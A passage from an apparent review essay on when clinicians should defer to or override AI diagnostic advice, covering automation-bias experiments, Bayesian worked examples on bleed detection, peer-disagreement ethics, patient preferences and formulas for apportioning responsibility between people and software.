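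*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had much worse results. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The results of the two experiments may differ partly because an extreme dose is easier to recognize than a mammogram in the wrong category.

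The best-known sign of under-reliance comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, an insignificant difference, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have seen good answers and rejected them. But they had to write their own questions to the model, so they may instead have asked poor ones and never received the right advice.

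### Does expertise protect people?

Doctors followed from about a sixth to four fifths of the wrong advice they received, depending on the experiment. Expertise might explain some of this variation. The largest recent comparison of experts and lay people is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a study that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

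The study's 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of them and wrong on two. Its advice raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. When the AI gave only its prediction and how confident it was, right advice raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. When a language model also explained the prediction in words, right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1.

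The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for a wide range of skin conditions. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

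This may be true, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only in cases doctors would otherwise have got right, so these physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen much, however readily they followed it.

The same figures suggest that the physicians often rejected right advice, although press accounts of the study presented them as resilient. With AI, they put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases and among their three answers in about 60%. Since the AI was right in about 79%, they must have seen the right diagnosis and left it out in roughly one case in five. In nearly half of all cases, they saw it and did not put it first.

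Better evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues classified participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and a higher proportion of students than physicians met this definition. But the definition also includes people who don't know enough to diagnose the cases the AI gets wrong, which may partly explain the study's finding that deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice.

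In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions also harmed the performance of the most experienced radiologists less, though still severely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided, and reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. Expertise therefore probably reduces harmful switches, but it may also increase harmful refusals, since people who trust their own judgment have less reason to listen to advice.

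### Explanations, order and stated confidence

Explanations sometimes reduce both errors by showing whether the advice rests on good reasons. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when the AI explained its predictions than when it didn't, and that the benefit did not depend on their experience. But in the skin study, explanations in fluent prose misled lay people more than other explanations did. Language-model explanations also seemed to help the primary care physicians in that study less than a prediction alone, though the difference was not significant.

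An explanation helps only if the reader can check it. In one of the skin photographs, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the two halves did not match. Someone with no medical training can see that the halves differ, but not that this doesn't prove the mole is a melanoma. Experts can check more, but they don't always try. In the sepsis simulation, eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians looked more at the AI's screen when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at its explanation or go back to the patient's chart.

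The timing of the advice also matters. Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and others after. The two groups' final decisions were equally accurate, but more of those who saw the suggestion first deferred to it. This increase was not statistically significant among lay people. Among physicians, it was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the suggestion came with language-model explanations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu calls the effect a form of automation bias. The study recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice.

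Asking doctors to decide first, however, seems to protect them from wrong advice partly by making them less receptive to any advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Researchers who record a first judgment may therefore find fewer harmful switches than occur in a hospital where the software's mark is already on the scan when the radiologist opens it.

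Another approach is to tell people how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

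The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may spot a mistake inserted into good advice fairly easily. They may be less useful when ChatGPT is wrong because a case is difficult, since they may then be wrong too. If they are, a green light would make the wrong advice more persuasive.

### How physicians reason themselves into each error

These rates do not explain why someone abandons a correct reading of a scan. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, an older study by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, investigated this by asking physicians to think aloud. Its main group was 47 novices, either medical students or doctors in their first year of practice. They used CT scans and lung measurements to decide whether each patient had COPD, a chronic lung disease. The researchers told them that the AI was 90% accurate but gave each of them one right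 and one wrong piece of advice.

The novices were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Their comments also revealed their first judgments. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 began with the right diagnosis, but only 24 ended with it. Of the 42 who noticed the right advice, eight began with the wrong diagnosis and four ended with it. If nobody abandoned a judgment that the AI confirmed, 12 of the 36 (33%) switched from the right diagnosis to a wrong one after wrong advice, and four of the eight (50%) kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice. The second rate could easily be due to chance, since it comes from only eight people.

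Jussupow and colleagues found five patterns of reasoning. The first is confirmation, in which a physician sees that the AI agrees with her and considers the case no further. This is reasonable if she has examined the scan. But some participants started from the advice and used it to interpret the scan. After the AI said that a healthy patient had COPD, one participant noticed that the lungs looked fairly normal in places, but she found some darker tissue and agreed with the AI. A count of harmful switches would not include her mistake, because she never formed a correct judgment to switch from.

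When the AI disagreed with them, some physicians judged whether they or the AI was more reliable instead of examining the evidence, which the researchers call belief conformity. One participant correctly recognized COPD, then saw that the AI disagreed. She wondered how accurate she and the tool were, said she would ask an expert in a real clinic, and gave the AI's answer without looking at the scan again. Others trusted themselves and dismissed the AI just as quickly, which is harmful whenever the AI is right.

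In self-justification, physicians returned only to the evidence that had led them to their first judgment. They usually concluded that they had been right, an approach that works only when the first judgment was correct.

System-justification means thinking only about why the AI gave its advice. One participant saw signs of COPD, read that the AI had ruled it out, and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit both the signs and the advice. Another rejected wrong advice because she thought one odd measurement had caused the AI's error, but all the measurements supported the right diagnosis. She reached the right answer through an explanation she had made up, and could have rejected right advice the same way. Physicians who explained the advice away like this were among the most confident and satisfied, so a doctor's confidence in overruling an AI is poor evidence that she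 was right to do so.

Physicians questioned both their own reasoning and the AI's only in the fifth pattern, active consideration. One participant set the advice aside, reread the scan from top to bottom, looked for anything that might support the AI, and kept her correct diagnosis.

The researchers also observed 12 experienced radiologists, who ignored conflicting advice more often than the novices did, even when the advice was right. But when it was wrong, they more often looked for a diagnosis that would fit it. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate with advice than the novices, though a group of 12 was too small to reveal a modest difference.

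Two radiologists can therefore sign the same wrong report and differ greatly in how well they can justify having followed the advice.

### Rare errors and real patients

In most of these experiments, between a sixth and a half of the advice was wrong. Doctors would soon stop using a system that was wrong that often. When errors are rarer, people have fewer chances to follow wrong advice, but they probably follow a larger share of it. Earlier research on automation, which Jussupow and colleagues review, found that people become less vigilant when a system usually performs well.

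Rare errors can be dangerous for an individual patient even if the system helps on average. Jussupow and colleagues calculate that if the AI had been right 90% of the time, their novices would have been right about 87% of the time, compared with 77% alone. This assumes that the novices would have caught the same share of errors. If they had caught none, they would still have been right about 81% of the time, because right advice helped them so much. In the skin study, language-model advice would have made lay people less accurate overall if the AI had been right about fewer than 61% of the photographs, assuming they reacted to right and wrong advice as they actually did.

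The experiments also differ from a night shift in time pressure. The radiologists who used GPT-4 had as long as they liked, and the physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case. Neither trial compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and a doctor with no time cannot check anything, so haste probably increases harmful switches. It might also increase harmful refusals, since dismissing an alarm can be quicker than investigating it. We cannot tell from these trials which effect is larger.

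Participants in experiments also lack many of the safeguards that protect patients in practice. They usually cannot examine the patient, order another test or get the kind of second opinion that many physicians in the sepsis simulation said they wanted. They also have not used the system every day for a year, and they know that their carelessness will not hurt anyone and that no one will hold them responsible for the result. Some of these differences probably make the experimental rates too high and others too low, so adjusting the figures in one direction would not correct for them.

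Hospitals could measure their own rates, but their ordinary records rarely show what a radiologist thought before she saw the software's result. If she dismisses one of the software's correct marks, the hospital may not learn of the mistake until the patient returns or someone rereads the scan. To measure the rates, a hospital would have to record her first reading of a sample of scans, keep the software's result and her final report, and have someone else establish later what each scan showed.

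## When should a person defer, and when should they override?

A hospital could record how often its radiologists followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. It still couldn't tell from those records how often they should have decided differently, because a decision's outcome doesn't settle whether it was reasonable. To judge that, we have to ask what the radiologist could have known when she made the decision.

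### Bad decisions and bad luck

Suppose two radiologists each dismiss the software's mark without looking at the scan. One patient is healthy, but the other has a bleed and dies. The radiologists decided equally badly, but only one did harm. Philosophers call this difference outcome luck. Someone who decides well can also be unlucky, such as a careful radiologist who misses a bleed too faint to see.

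Philosophers disagree about whether outcome luck should affect blame. Some say the two careless radiologists deserve the same blame because they did the same thing. Others think the one whose patient died deserves more, just as most of us are angrier with a drunk driver who kills someone than with one who gets home safely. But neither view helps a radiologist decide whether to follow advice, since she doesn't yet know the outcome.

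Reviewers know the outcome, which can make them unfair. People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows the patient died of a bleed knows there is one to find, but the radiologist had to work out whether there was one. The software's advice can make this bias worse, because a radiologist who ignored a correct mark looks reckless and one who followed a wrong mark looks gullible. A fairer test would be to see what other radiologists do when they get the same scan and advice, mixed in with ordinary scans, without knowing the outcome.

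Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, say that a physician is normally justified in a diagnosis if a second physician reaches the same one, even if both are wrong. Mishra, in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, applies the knowledge condition for blame to clinicians who use software. A radiologist ought to know, among other things, how often the software is wrong.

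### A flag that is probably false

In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 head scans show a bleed. The software flags 90% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the scans without one (its specificity). It therefore flags 45 of the 50 scans with a bleed, but also 95 of the 950 without one.

The software is wrong on 95 of its 140 flags, a false discovery rate of 68%, and on five of its 860 all-clears, a false omission rate of 0.6%. Most of the flags are wrong because healthy scans are so common that the tenth it wrongly flags outnumber all the bleeds. If half of the scans showed a bleed, its false discovery rate would be only 10%.

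Doctors often get this wrong. Shahar (2021), in *The Ethical Implications of Shared Medical Decision Making*, cites research in which physicians seemed to confuse a test's sensitivity with the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. Their estimates of the chance of cancer were about ten times too high. Training may not be enough to solve the problem, since in another study that Shahar cites, teaching physicians to estimate the probability of strep throat did not change how they treated it. (Whether jurors take any notice of error rates is a separate question.)

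A radiologist with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% then reads a flagged scan and sees no bleed. If her errors are independent of the software's, she is no more likely to miss a bleed that the software missed than one that it found. She would then see no bleed on about 7 of the 45 flagged scans that have one, and on about 90 of the 95 that don't. The chance that this patient has a bleed is therefore about 7 in 97, or 7%.

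Whether she should act on the flag depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a repeat scan would settle the question, and missing a bleed is 50 times as bad as an unneeded scan. If *p* is the chance of a bleed and an unneeded scan counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 50 × *p* from dismissing the flag and 1 − *p* from repeating the scan. Repeating the scan is better when 50 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the threshold for *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. The chance here is 7%, so she should order the repeat scan, even though she is probably right that the patient is healthy. If a miss were only ten times as bad as an unneeded scan, the threshold would be about 9%, and she could reasonably dismiss the flag.

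The doctor can therefore follow the software's advice to check a scan even if she thinks the scan is healthy. Her judgment may be sound, but it doesn't settle whether to check. People who say that a doctor should "trust her own judgment" when she disagrees with an AI often overlook this.

A radiologist who dismissed every such flag would be right 93% of the time. For each patient she harmed, she would spare about 13 others a pointless scan, so from her own experience the flags would seem safe to ignore. Because her decisions would usually turn out well, she might go on deciding badly for months before anyone noticed.

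### When both readers miss the same bleeds

The assumption that the errors are independent matters a lot. Suppose instead that the five bleeds the software misses are very faint, and the radiologist misses them too. Her overall sensitivity is still 85%, and her false alarms are still independent of the software's. The table gives the chance of a bleed in each situation.

| Software | Radiologist | Errors independent | She misses every bleed it misses |
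|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the scan | Sees a bleed | 89% | 90% |
| Flags the scan | Sees nothing | 7% | 2.7% |
| Clears the scan | Sees a bleed | 9% | 0% |
| Clears the scan | Sees nothing | 0.1% | 0.6% |

If the radiologist's errors and the software's are independent, she should order a check whenever either of them finds a bleed. She would then follow the software when it flags a scan she thinks is clear, and override it when it clears a scan on which she sees a bleed. Together they would miss fewer than one of the 50 bleeds on average, whereas the software would miss five on its own and the radiologist seven or eight.

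If she misses every bleed that the software misses, she should give its flags less weight, because she would have seen most of the bleeds it finds. When she sees nothing on a flagged scan, the chance of a bleed is now only just above the 2% threshold. When she sees a bleed on a scan that the software has cleared, she is always wrong, so she should defer. When they agree that a scan is healthy, that is also weaker evidence than before, because both now miss the same five bleeds.

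Working with software therefore helps most when the person and the software make different mistakes, as *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) also points out. In the multicenter comparison of bleed detection described earlier, the radiologists and the AI never missed the same bleed, but they read the scans separately. A radiologist who only glances at scans the software has cleared will begin to miss the bleeds it misses, and will lose much of the benefit of having two readers.

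Mishra makes a related point about two imaginary AI models, both more accurate than a particular clinician. The first is right in every case where she is right, and in some others too. The second is more accurate still, but is wrong in some cases where she is right. Mishra thinks she should defer completely to the first model when they disagree, and only partly to the second, even though the second is better. (He accepts that this may not hold if the first model is only barely better than she is and the second is far better.)

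A radiologist cannot tell from sensitivity and specificity which kind of model she has. Mishra therefore wants developers to publish how often their software and clinicians disagreed and which was right. This would take little work, since researchers only have to compare the software's and the clinicians' readings of the same scans with the correct diagnoses, and the clinicians need not use the software. Without such figures, a radiologist has to guess how much a disagreement should worry her.

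### Is the software a colleague?

Philosophers have written a lot about what to do when an equally competent person, or "epistemic peer", disagrees with you. On the equal weight view, you should give your peer's opinion as much weight as your own. If one doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of a disease and her peer thinks 70%, both should move to 50%. On the steadfast view, disagreement alone does not require you to change your mind.

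Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, apply this idea to AI. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. Because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, they write, "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice". But they find it hard to say how much weight the algorithm deserves when nobody can see how it reached its answer. They conclude overall that using such algorithms involves trade-offs.

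It is unclear when software counts as a peer. Mishra cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which the best AI models had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the best human readers. If such small differences make the models superior, hardly anything will ever count as a peer, and any other cutoff looks arbitrary. The figures are now old, but this problem remains.

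Averaging is also a poor way to combine two opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests adding the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescaling the result, which amounts to an average. In the worked example, the chance of a bleed is 32% given only the software's flag and 47% given only the radiologist's positive reading. When both find a bleed, averaging gives about 40%, but the true figure is 89% if their errors are independent, because each provides separate evidence. When the software flags a scan and the radiologist sees nothing, averaging gives about 16%, more than twice the true figure.

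In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners estimated the cancer risk of hypothetical patients in British-style general practice cases, then saw the output of a real risk calculator. On average, they gave their own judgment and the calculator equal weight. This is better than ignoring the calculator, but equal weight is right only if both are equally reliable and averaging is the right way to combine them.

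A better method is to start from how common the disease is and treat each reading as evidence, as the worked example does. Mishra has doubts about this approach. If the radiologist's own opinion is the starting point, the calculation accounts for the software's reliability but not hers, so an excellent and a mediocre radiologist with the same opinion would revise that opinion by the same amount. If her opinion is treated as evidence instead, Mishra says, there is no starting point left. However, the share of similar patients who have a bleed can be the starting point. The radiologist usually lacks a record of how her errors relate to the software's.

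### Advice without reasons

Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor who disagrees with software is not disagreeing with a peer. Two doctors can explain their reasoning and challenge each other's, but a doctor can't argue with software, however accurate it is. If she accepts its advice, she relies on something she cannot confirm, and if she rejects it, she may be unable to say why it is wrong. She must justify the final diagnosis because she is responsible for it.

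They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor can proceed if the software confirms her diagnosis but should ask another doctor if it contradicts her. In the worked example, the radiologist and the software disagree on 144 of the 1,000 scans, so a second person has to read only those scans instead of all 1,000. If a second radiologist, as good as the first and independent of her, also sees nothing on a flagged scan, the chance of a bleed falls from 7% to about 1.2%, and they can reasonably dismiss the flag. In practice, the figure would probably be higher, because radiologists with similar training tend to find the same scans difficult.

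The rule works only if the doctor makes her own diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that she might look at the software's answer and then adjust her diagnosis to fit it. They suggest either software that gives its answer only after she has committed to a diagnosis, or appealing to doctors' ethics. The software is the safer choice, because some doctors in the experiments described earlier readily deferred when they saw the advice first.

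The rule has a more serious problem when the doctor and the software agree. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that a doctor who agrees with the software needs to justify her decision as much as one who disagrees. The worked example supports them. If doctor and software tend to miss the same faint bleeds, the rule sends many disagreements to a second doctor but not the most dangerous scans. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore also have someone reread a sample of the scans on which doctor and software agreed.

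The claim that software cannot give reasons also needs updating. Kempt and Nagel had diagnostic systems of around 2021 in mind, and today's language models explain their answers and respond to objections. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, doubt that even explainable systems offer what a colleague does, since the physician must still judge whether an explanation is sound. As we have seen, fluent explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive.

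Deference can still be justified without reasons. Mishra argues that a good track record can justify relying on software that nobody can explain, and Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, attribute a similar view to Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. This seems right, because we rely on many tests without knowing how they work. But a track record describes an average, and a reason may show that the present case is an exception. If the radiologist can see that the software has flagged a harmless calcium deposit, its false discovery rate is no longer much help in judging this scan. She needs good figures to decide how far to defer by default, and should depart from that default only when she has good reasons.

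### What always deferring would leave out

Pozzi and colleagues quote Bjerring and Busch, who argue that, as far as knowledge is concerned, a doctor ought to align her verdict with that of a more accurate AI. They also argue that doing so would violate the principles of patient-centered medicine.

A doctor who always deferred to the software would have made one judgment, that it was good enough. But she would add nothing to the diagnosis of any particular patient, and her signature would mean only that she had seen the output. In the worked example, always deferring would mean missing five bleeds instead of fewer than one. Complete deference would therefore be justified only if the software, besides being more accurate overall, were right in every case where she would have been.

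The software analyzes only the scan, but she may also know that the patient fell down the stairs this morning or takes blood thinners. Mishra suggests that she first compare her reading of the scan with the software's and then consider everything else. She should also ask whether the software has been tested on patients like hers. In the research he cites, sensitivity fell by 3.1 percentage points and specificity by 0.8 when researchers tested models on data from outside the original sample.

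None of this supports a general policy of overriding. Pozzi and colleagues point out that many guidelines require humans to be able to overrule an AI but do not specify when they should. They give the example of a 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park. Staff overruled a computerized safety system that had correctly stopped the ride, and five people suffered serious injuries. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* suggests that future doctors may be too willing to overrule AI. Of 833 students, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm's, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should prevail.

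Pozzi and colleagues prefer to treat disagreement as a reason to think again. In their hypothetical example, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor recommends monitoring without treatment. Asking a second doctor could cause a dangerous delay or produce a third opinion. But the AI's recommendation might lead the first doctor to consider a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. Reconsidering in this way is sensible, though a compromise is not always better than either original option, and the doctor still has to choose. The patient is also worried about bleeding because of a bad experience with blood thinners, and data about other patients can't show how much that worry should count.

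### What the patient wants

Some advice is wrong only for a particular patient. Shahar gives the example of cancer of the larynx. Surgery offers slightly better odds of surviving five years than radiation, but patients can lose their speech. When researchers asked people to choose, a substantial minority preferred radiation. Software that recommends surgery to maximize survival would give those people the wrong advice, even if its predictions were perfect.

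Mishra gives Watson for Oncology as a real example of this problem. It ranked cancer treatments by how long patients could expect to live, without making this explicit. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns of a new paternalism in which "computer knows best". One remedy is to build software that can take different values into account. Mishra replies that a doctor can also ask what the patient wants and reorder the list herself. This works if she understands the treatments well enough, but would fail if the software's calculations became too complex for her to redo.

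Shahar proposes a three-way model in which the patient supplies the preferences, the physician supplies the medical knowledge, and a computer combines them. The physician establishes the diagnosis and the available treatments, and chooses a computer model with current estimates of the treatments' effects. She then helps the patient express his preferences, perhaps with the computer's help. The computer calculates which treatment has the highest expected utility, which is the average value to this patient of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The physician explains the result, and she and the patient vary the figures to see whether the recommendation changes.

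Suppose 70% of patients survive for five years after surgery and 60% after radiation. A patient who considers life without speech 80% as good as life with it would score surgery at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and radiation at 0.60, so he should choose radiation. Another patient, who considers it 95% as good, would score surgery at about 0.67 and should choose surgery. But if only half of patients survived after radiation, the first patient should choose surgery too, so he needs to know how certain the survival figures are.

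Shahar limits the model to non-emergency decisions in which there is more than one option and the patient's preferences could affect the choice. There must also be enough time, and it must be possible to find out those preferences and estimate the likely outcomes. A possible brain bleed at four in the morning rarely meets these conditions.

The model is attractive where the conditions hold, but Shahar is too confident that the computer is objective. Someone has to choose the survival estimates and write the questions, and Shahar himself cites evidence that people's choices depend on how a question is framed. Many patients also lack settled preferences about situations they have never experienced, and may need a conversation to form them.

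Patients would need to know more than they often do now. In a 1999 study of 1,057 recorded consultations, cited by Shahar, only 9% met the researchers' standard for informed decision making. Mishra argues that patients need to understand their options and the risks, benefits and uncertainties of each. They don't usually need to know how the software reached its recommendation, he argues, because few could evaluate the reasoning. Those who want to assess the recommendation could learn about the software's track record, the patients whose data it was trained on, and how well it works for people like them. They should also know what it is designed to maximize. Mishra accepts that some patients may value a medical explanation even if it would not change their choice, just as someone might want to know that an operation will leave a scar.

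A doctor could also tell the patient that the software disagrees with her, and let him choose. Almost a third of the German students (30.5%) agreed that patients should decide in such cases. But *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients cannot reasonably choose between two authorities when they are not equipped to assess either. *The Deception of Certainty* relates such conflicts to what philosophers call the novice/two-expert problem. The label fits the patient better than the doctor, who is an expert herself.

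The objection is sound when the disagreement is about facts. A patient can decide whether a better chance of survival is worth losing his voice, but not whether a shadow on his scan is a bleed. If the software's estimate of his chances of survival differs from the doctor's, she has to decide which one to rely on, or how uncertain to be, before she can usefully ask him what he wants.

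## Can each party's share be calculated?

Engineers and computer scientists have proposed formulas for calculating how much each party contributed to a wrong decision. Some measure how much the person adds to the software across many decisions. Others test whether a single outcome would have been different if one of the parties had acted differently.

### How much the person adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as her unique share in determining the final action. They calculate it from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that we can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. For software that only advises, the formula is:

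share = H(action given output) / H(action)

H(action) is our uncertainty, before seeing the software's output, about what the person will do, and H(action given output) is our uncertainty after seeing it. Her share is 1 if the output doesn't help us predict her action at all, and 0 if it lets us predict her action exactly.

Suppose the software marks half of all scans, and a radiologist agrees with it on 90% of the marked scans and 90% of the unmarked ones. Before we see the output, she is equally likely to report a bleed or a healthy scan, so H(action) is 1 bit. After we see it, there is a 90% chance that she will agree. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so her share is 0.47. If she agreed 99% of the time, her share would be 0.08.

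Her share is higher than the proportion of results she rejects, which is 10% in the first case, because someone who knows the output still can't tell which results she will reject.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that identifies targets but lets its operator overrule it. They assume she is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is. Her share then depends mainly on how well she can tell targets from other objects compared with the system. In their example, it falls below 20% if the system is more than twice as good at this as she is, and almost to zero if it is more than three times as good. Her share is the same whether she has to approve each attack or can only stop it.

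They conclude that keeping a person "in the loop" does not guarantee that she has much influence. If people still hold her responsible for the system's mistakes, she may face unjustified legal liability and blame herself for harm she did very little to cause.

### Theoretical, measured and felt shares

Real people are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with the behavior of 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who saw rectangles of varying length and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a classification system's result for each item. For half of the students, defective and good items differed clearly in length, and for the other half, the lengths overlapped a good deal. Every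 student completed 100 trials with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time.

In the table, the theoretical share is what a perfectly rational person would have, and the measured share is what the formula gives for the students' actual choices. The felt share is their average rating, from 1 to 7, on three questions about how much they had contributed.

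| Student's task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model did well except when students with the hard task used the accurate system. They should have left almost everything to it, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Instead, they overestimated their own ability and kept nearly half of the decision for themselves, a large share that was a sign of under-reliance.

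In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was set to balance the two kinds of error as the students' payoffs did, and the measured share was 43%, again far above the theoretical 12%. The other was set to let almost no defective item through, so it showed a red light for about 80% of items, and only about half of those were defective. With this system, the theoretical share was 73% and the measured share was 85%. A person can therefore have good reason to overrule even a very capable system if its designers worried more about one kind of error than she does.

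Across the six combinations of student and system, the average measured share correlated at 0.98 with the theoretical share and 0.94 with the felt share. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the model predicts both behavior and feelings. But a high correlation shows only that the shares rise and fall together. The model can still be badly wrong about their size, as it was when it predicted 12% and the students' share was 46%.

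The students' felt share also seems to have depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they actually contributed. It is also a narrow measure of felt responsibility, because the three questions were about relying on the system, not about guilt or blame. The students also answered a separate question about whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with the hard task and the accurate system gave an average answer of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two ratings may not be comparable, but they would make sense if the students thought someone who contributes little can still be responsible.

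### Why a large share is not always a good one

The example of the four imaginary radiologists who each read 100 scans shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose the software marked half of the scans and each radiologist disagreed with it equally often on marked and unmarked scans.

| Radiologist | Agreement with the software | Share | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always defers) | 100% | 0 | 80% |
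| B (defers in half of the disagreements, no matter who is right) | 80% | 0.72 | 80% |
| C (never defers) | 60% | 0.97 | 80% |
| D (defers only when the software is right) | 80% | 0.72 | 100% |

B and D have the same share, although D is far more accurate. The formula uses only the software's output and the radiologist's decision, not the patient's actual condition, so rejecting the software's advice counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. A radiologist who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1, and one who always did the opposite of what it advised would have a share of 0, because her decisions would be perfectly predictable from the software's output.

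A low share can also result from either care or neglect. A radiologist may agree with 99% of a system's results because she checks every scan and the system is excellent, or because she has stopped looking at the scans. Her share is 0.08 in both cases, but she has neglected her duty only in the second.

The formula also probably doesn't always measure causal responsibility. Suppose that half of the scans show a bleed, and that a radiologist and the software read them in separate rooms. Each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of scans, so her share is only 0.45, although the software had no influence on her. Douer and Meyer could reply that they are measuring her *unique* contribution, and that the software also found most of what she found. That measure is useful to a hospital deciding whether it needs her, but it doesn't show that the software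 caused half of her decisions.

The share is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to work out how much the radiologist contributed to one patient's death. Douer and Meyer intended this because they want to help designers compare systems before an accident happens. The formula assumes that the person and the system perform consistently, which is unlikely if the radiologist is tired or the developer has just updated the software.

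### Who made the difference

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the best-known measure for a single event. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what she did. If she was not a cause of the outcome, her degree of responsibility is 0.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before one more voter could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. Like the test of a necessary element in a sufficient set, this method can count something as a cause even if the outcome would have happened without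 it. Halpern (2014) compares the two approaches in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

In the earlier case of wrong advice, the software left a bleed unmarked, the radiologist only glanced at the scan, and the hospital had no second reader. If changing any one of these would have been enough to catch the bleed, the software, the radiologist and the hospital each have a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole, and we can't use them to divide compensation between the parties.

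When the software correctly marks a bleed and the doctor dismisses the mark, her degree of responsibility is 1, because the patient would have received treatment if she had taken the mark seriously. The software's degree is 0, because removing its mark would not have helped the patient.

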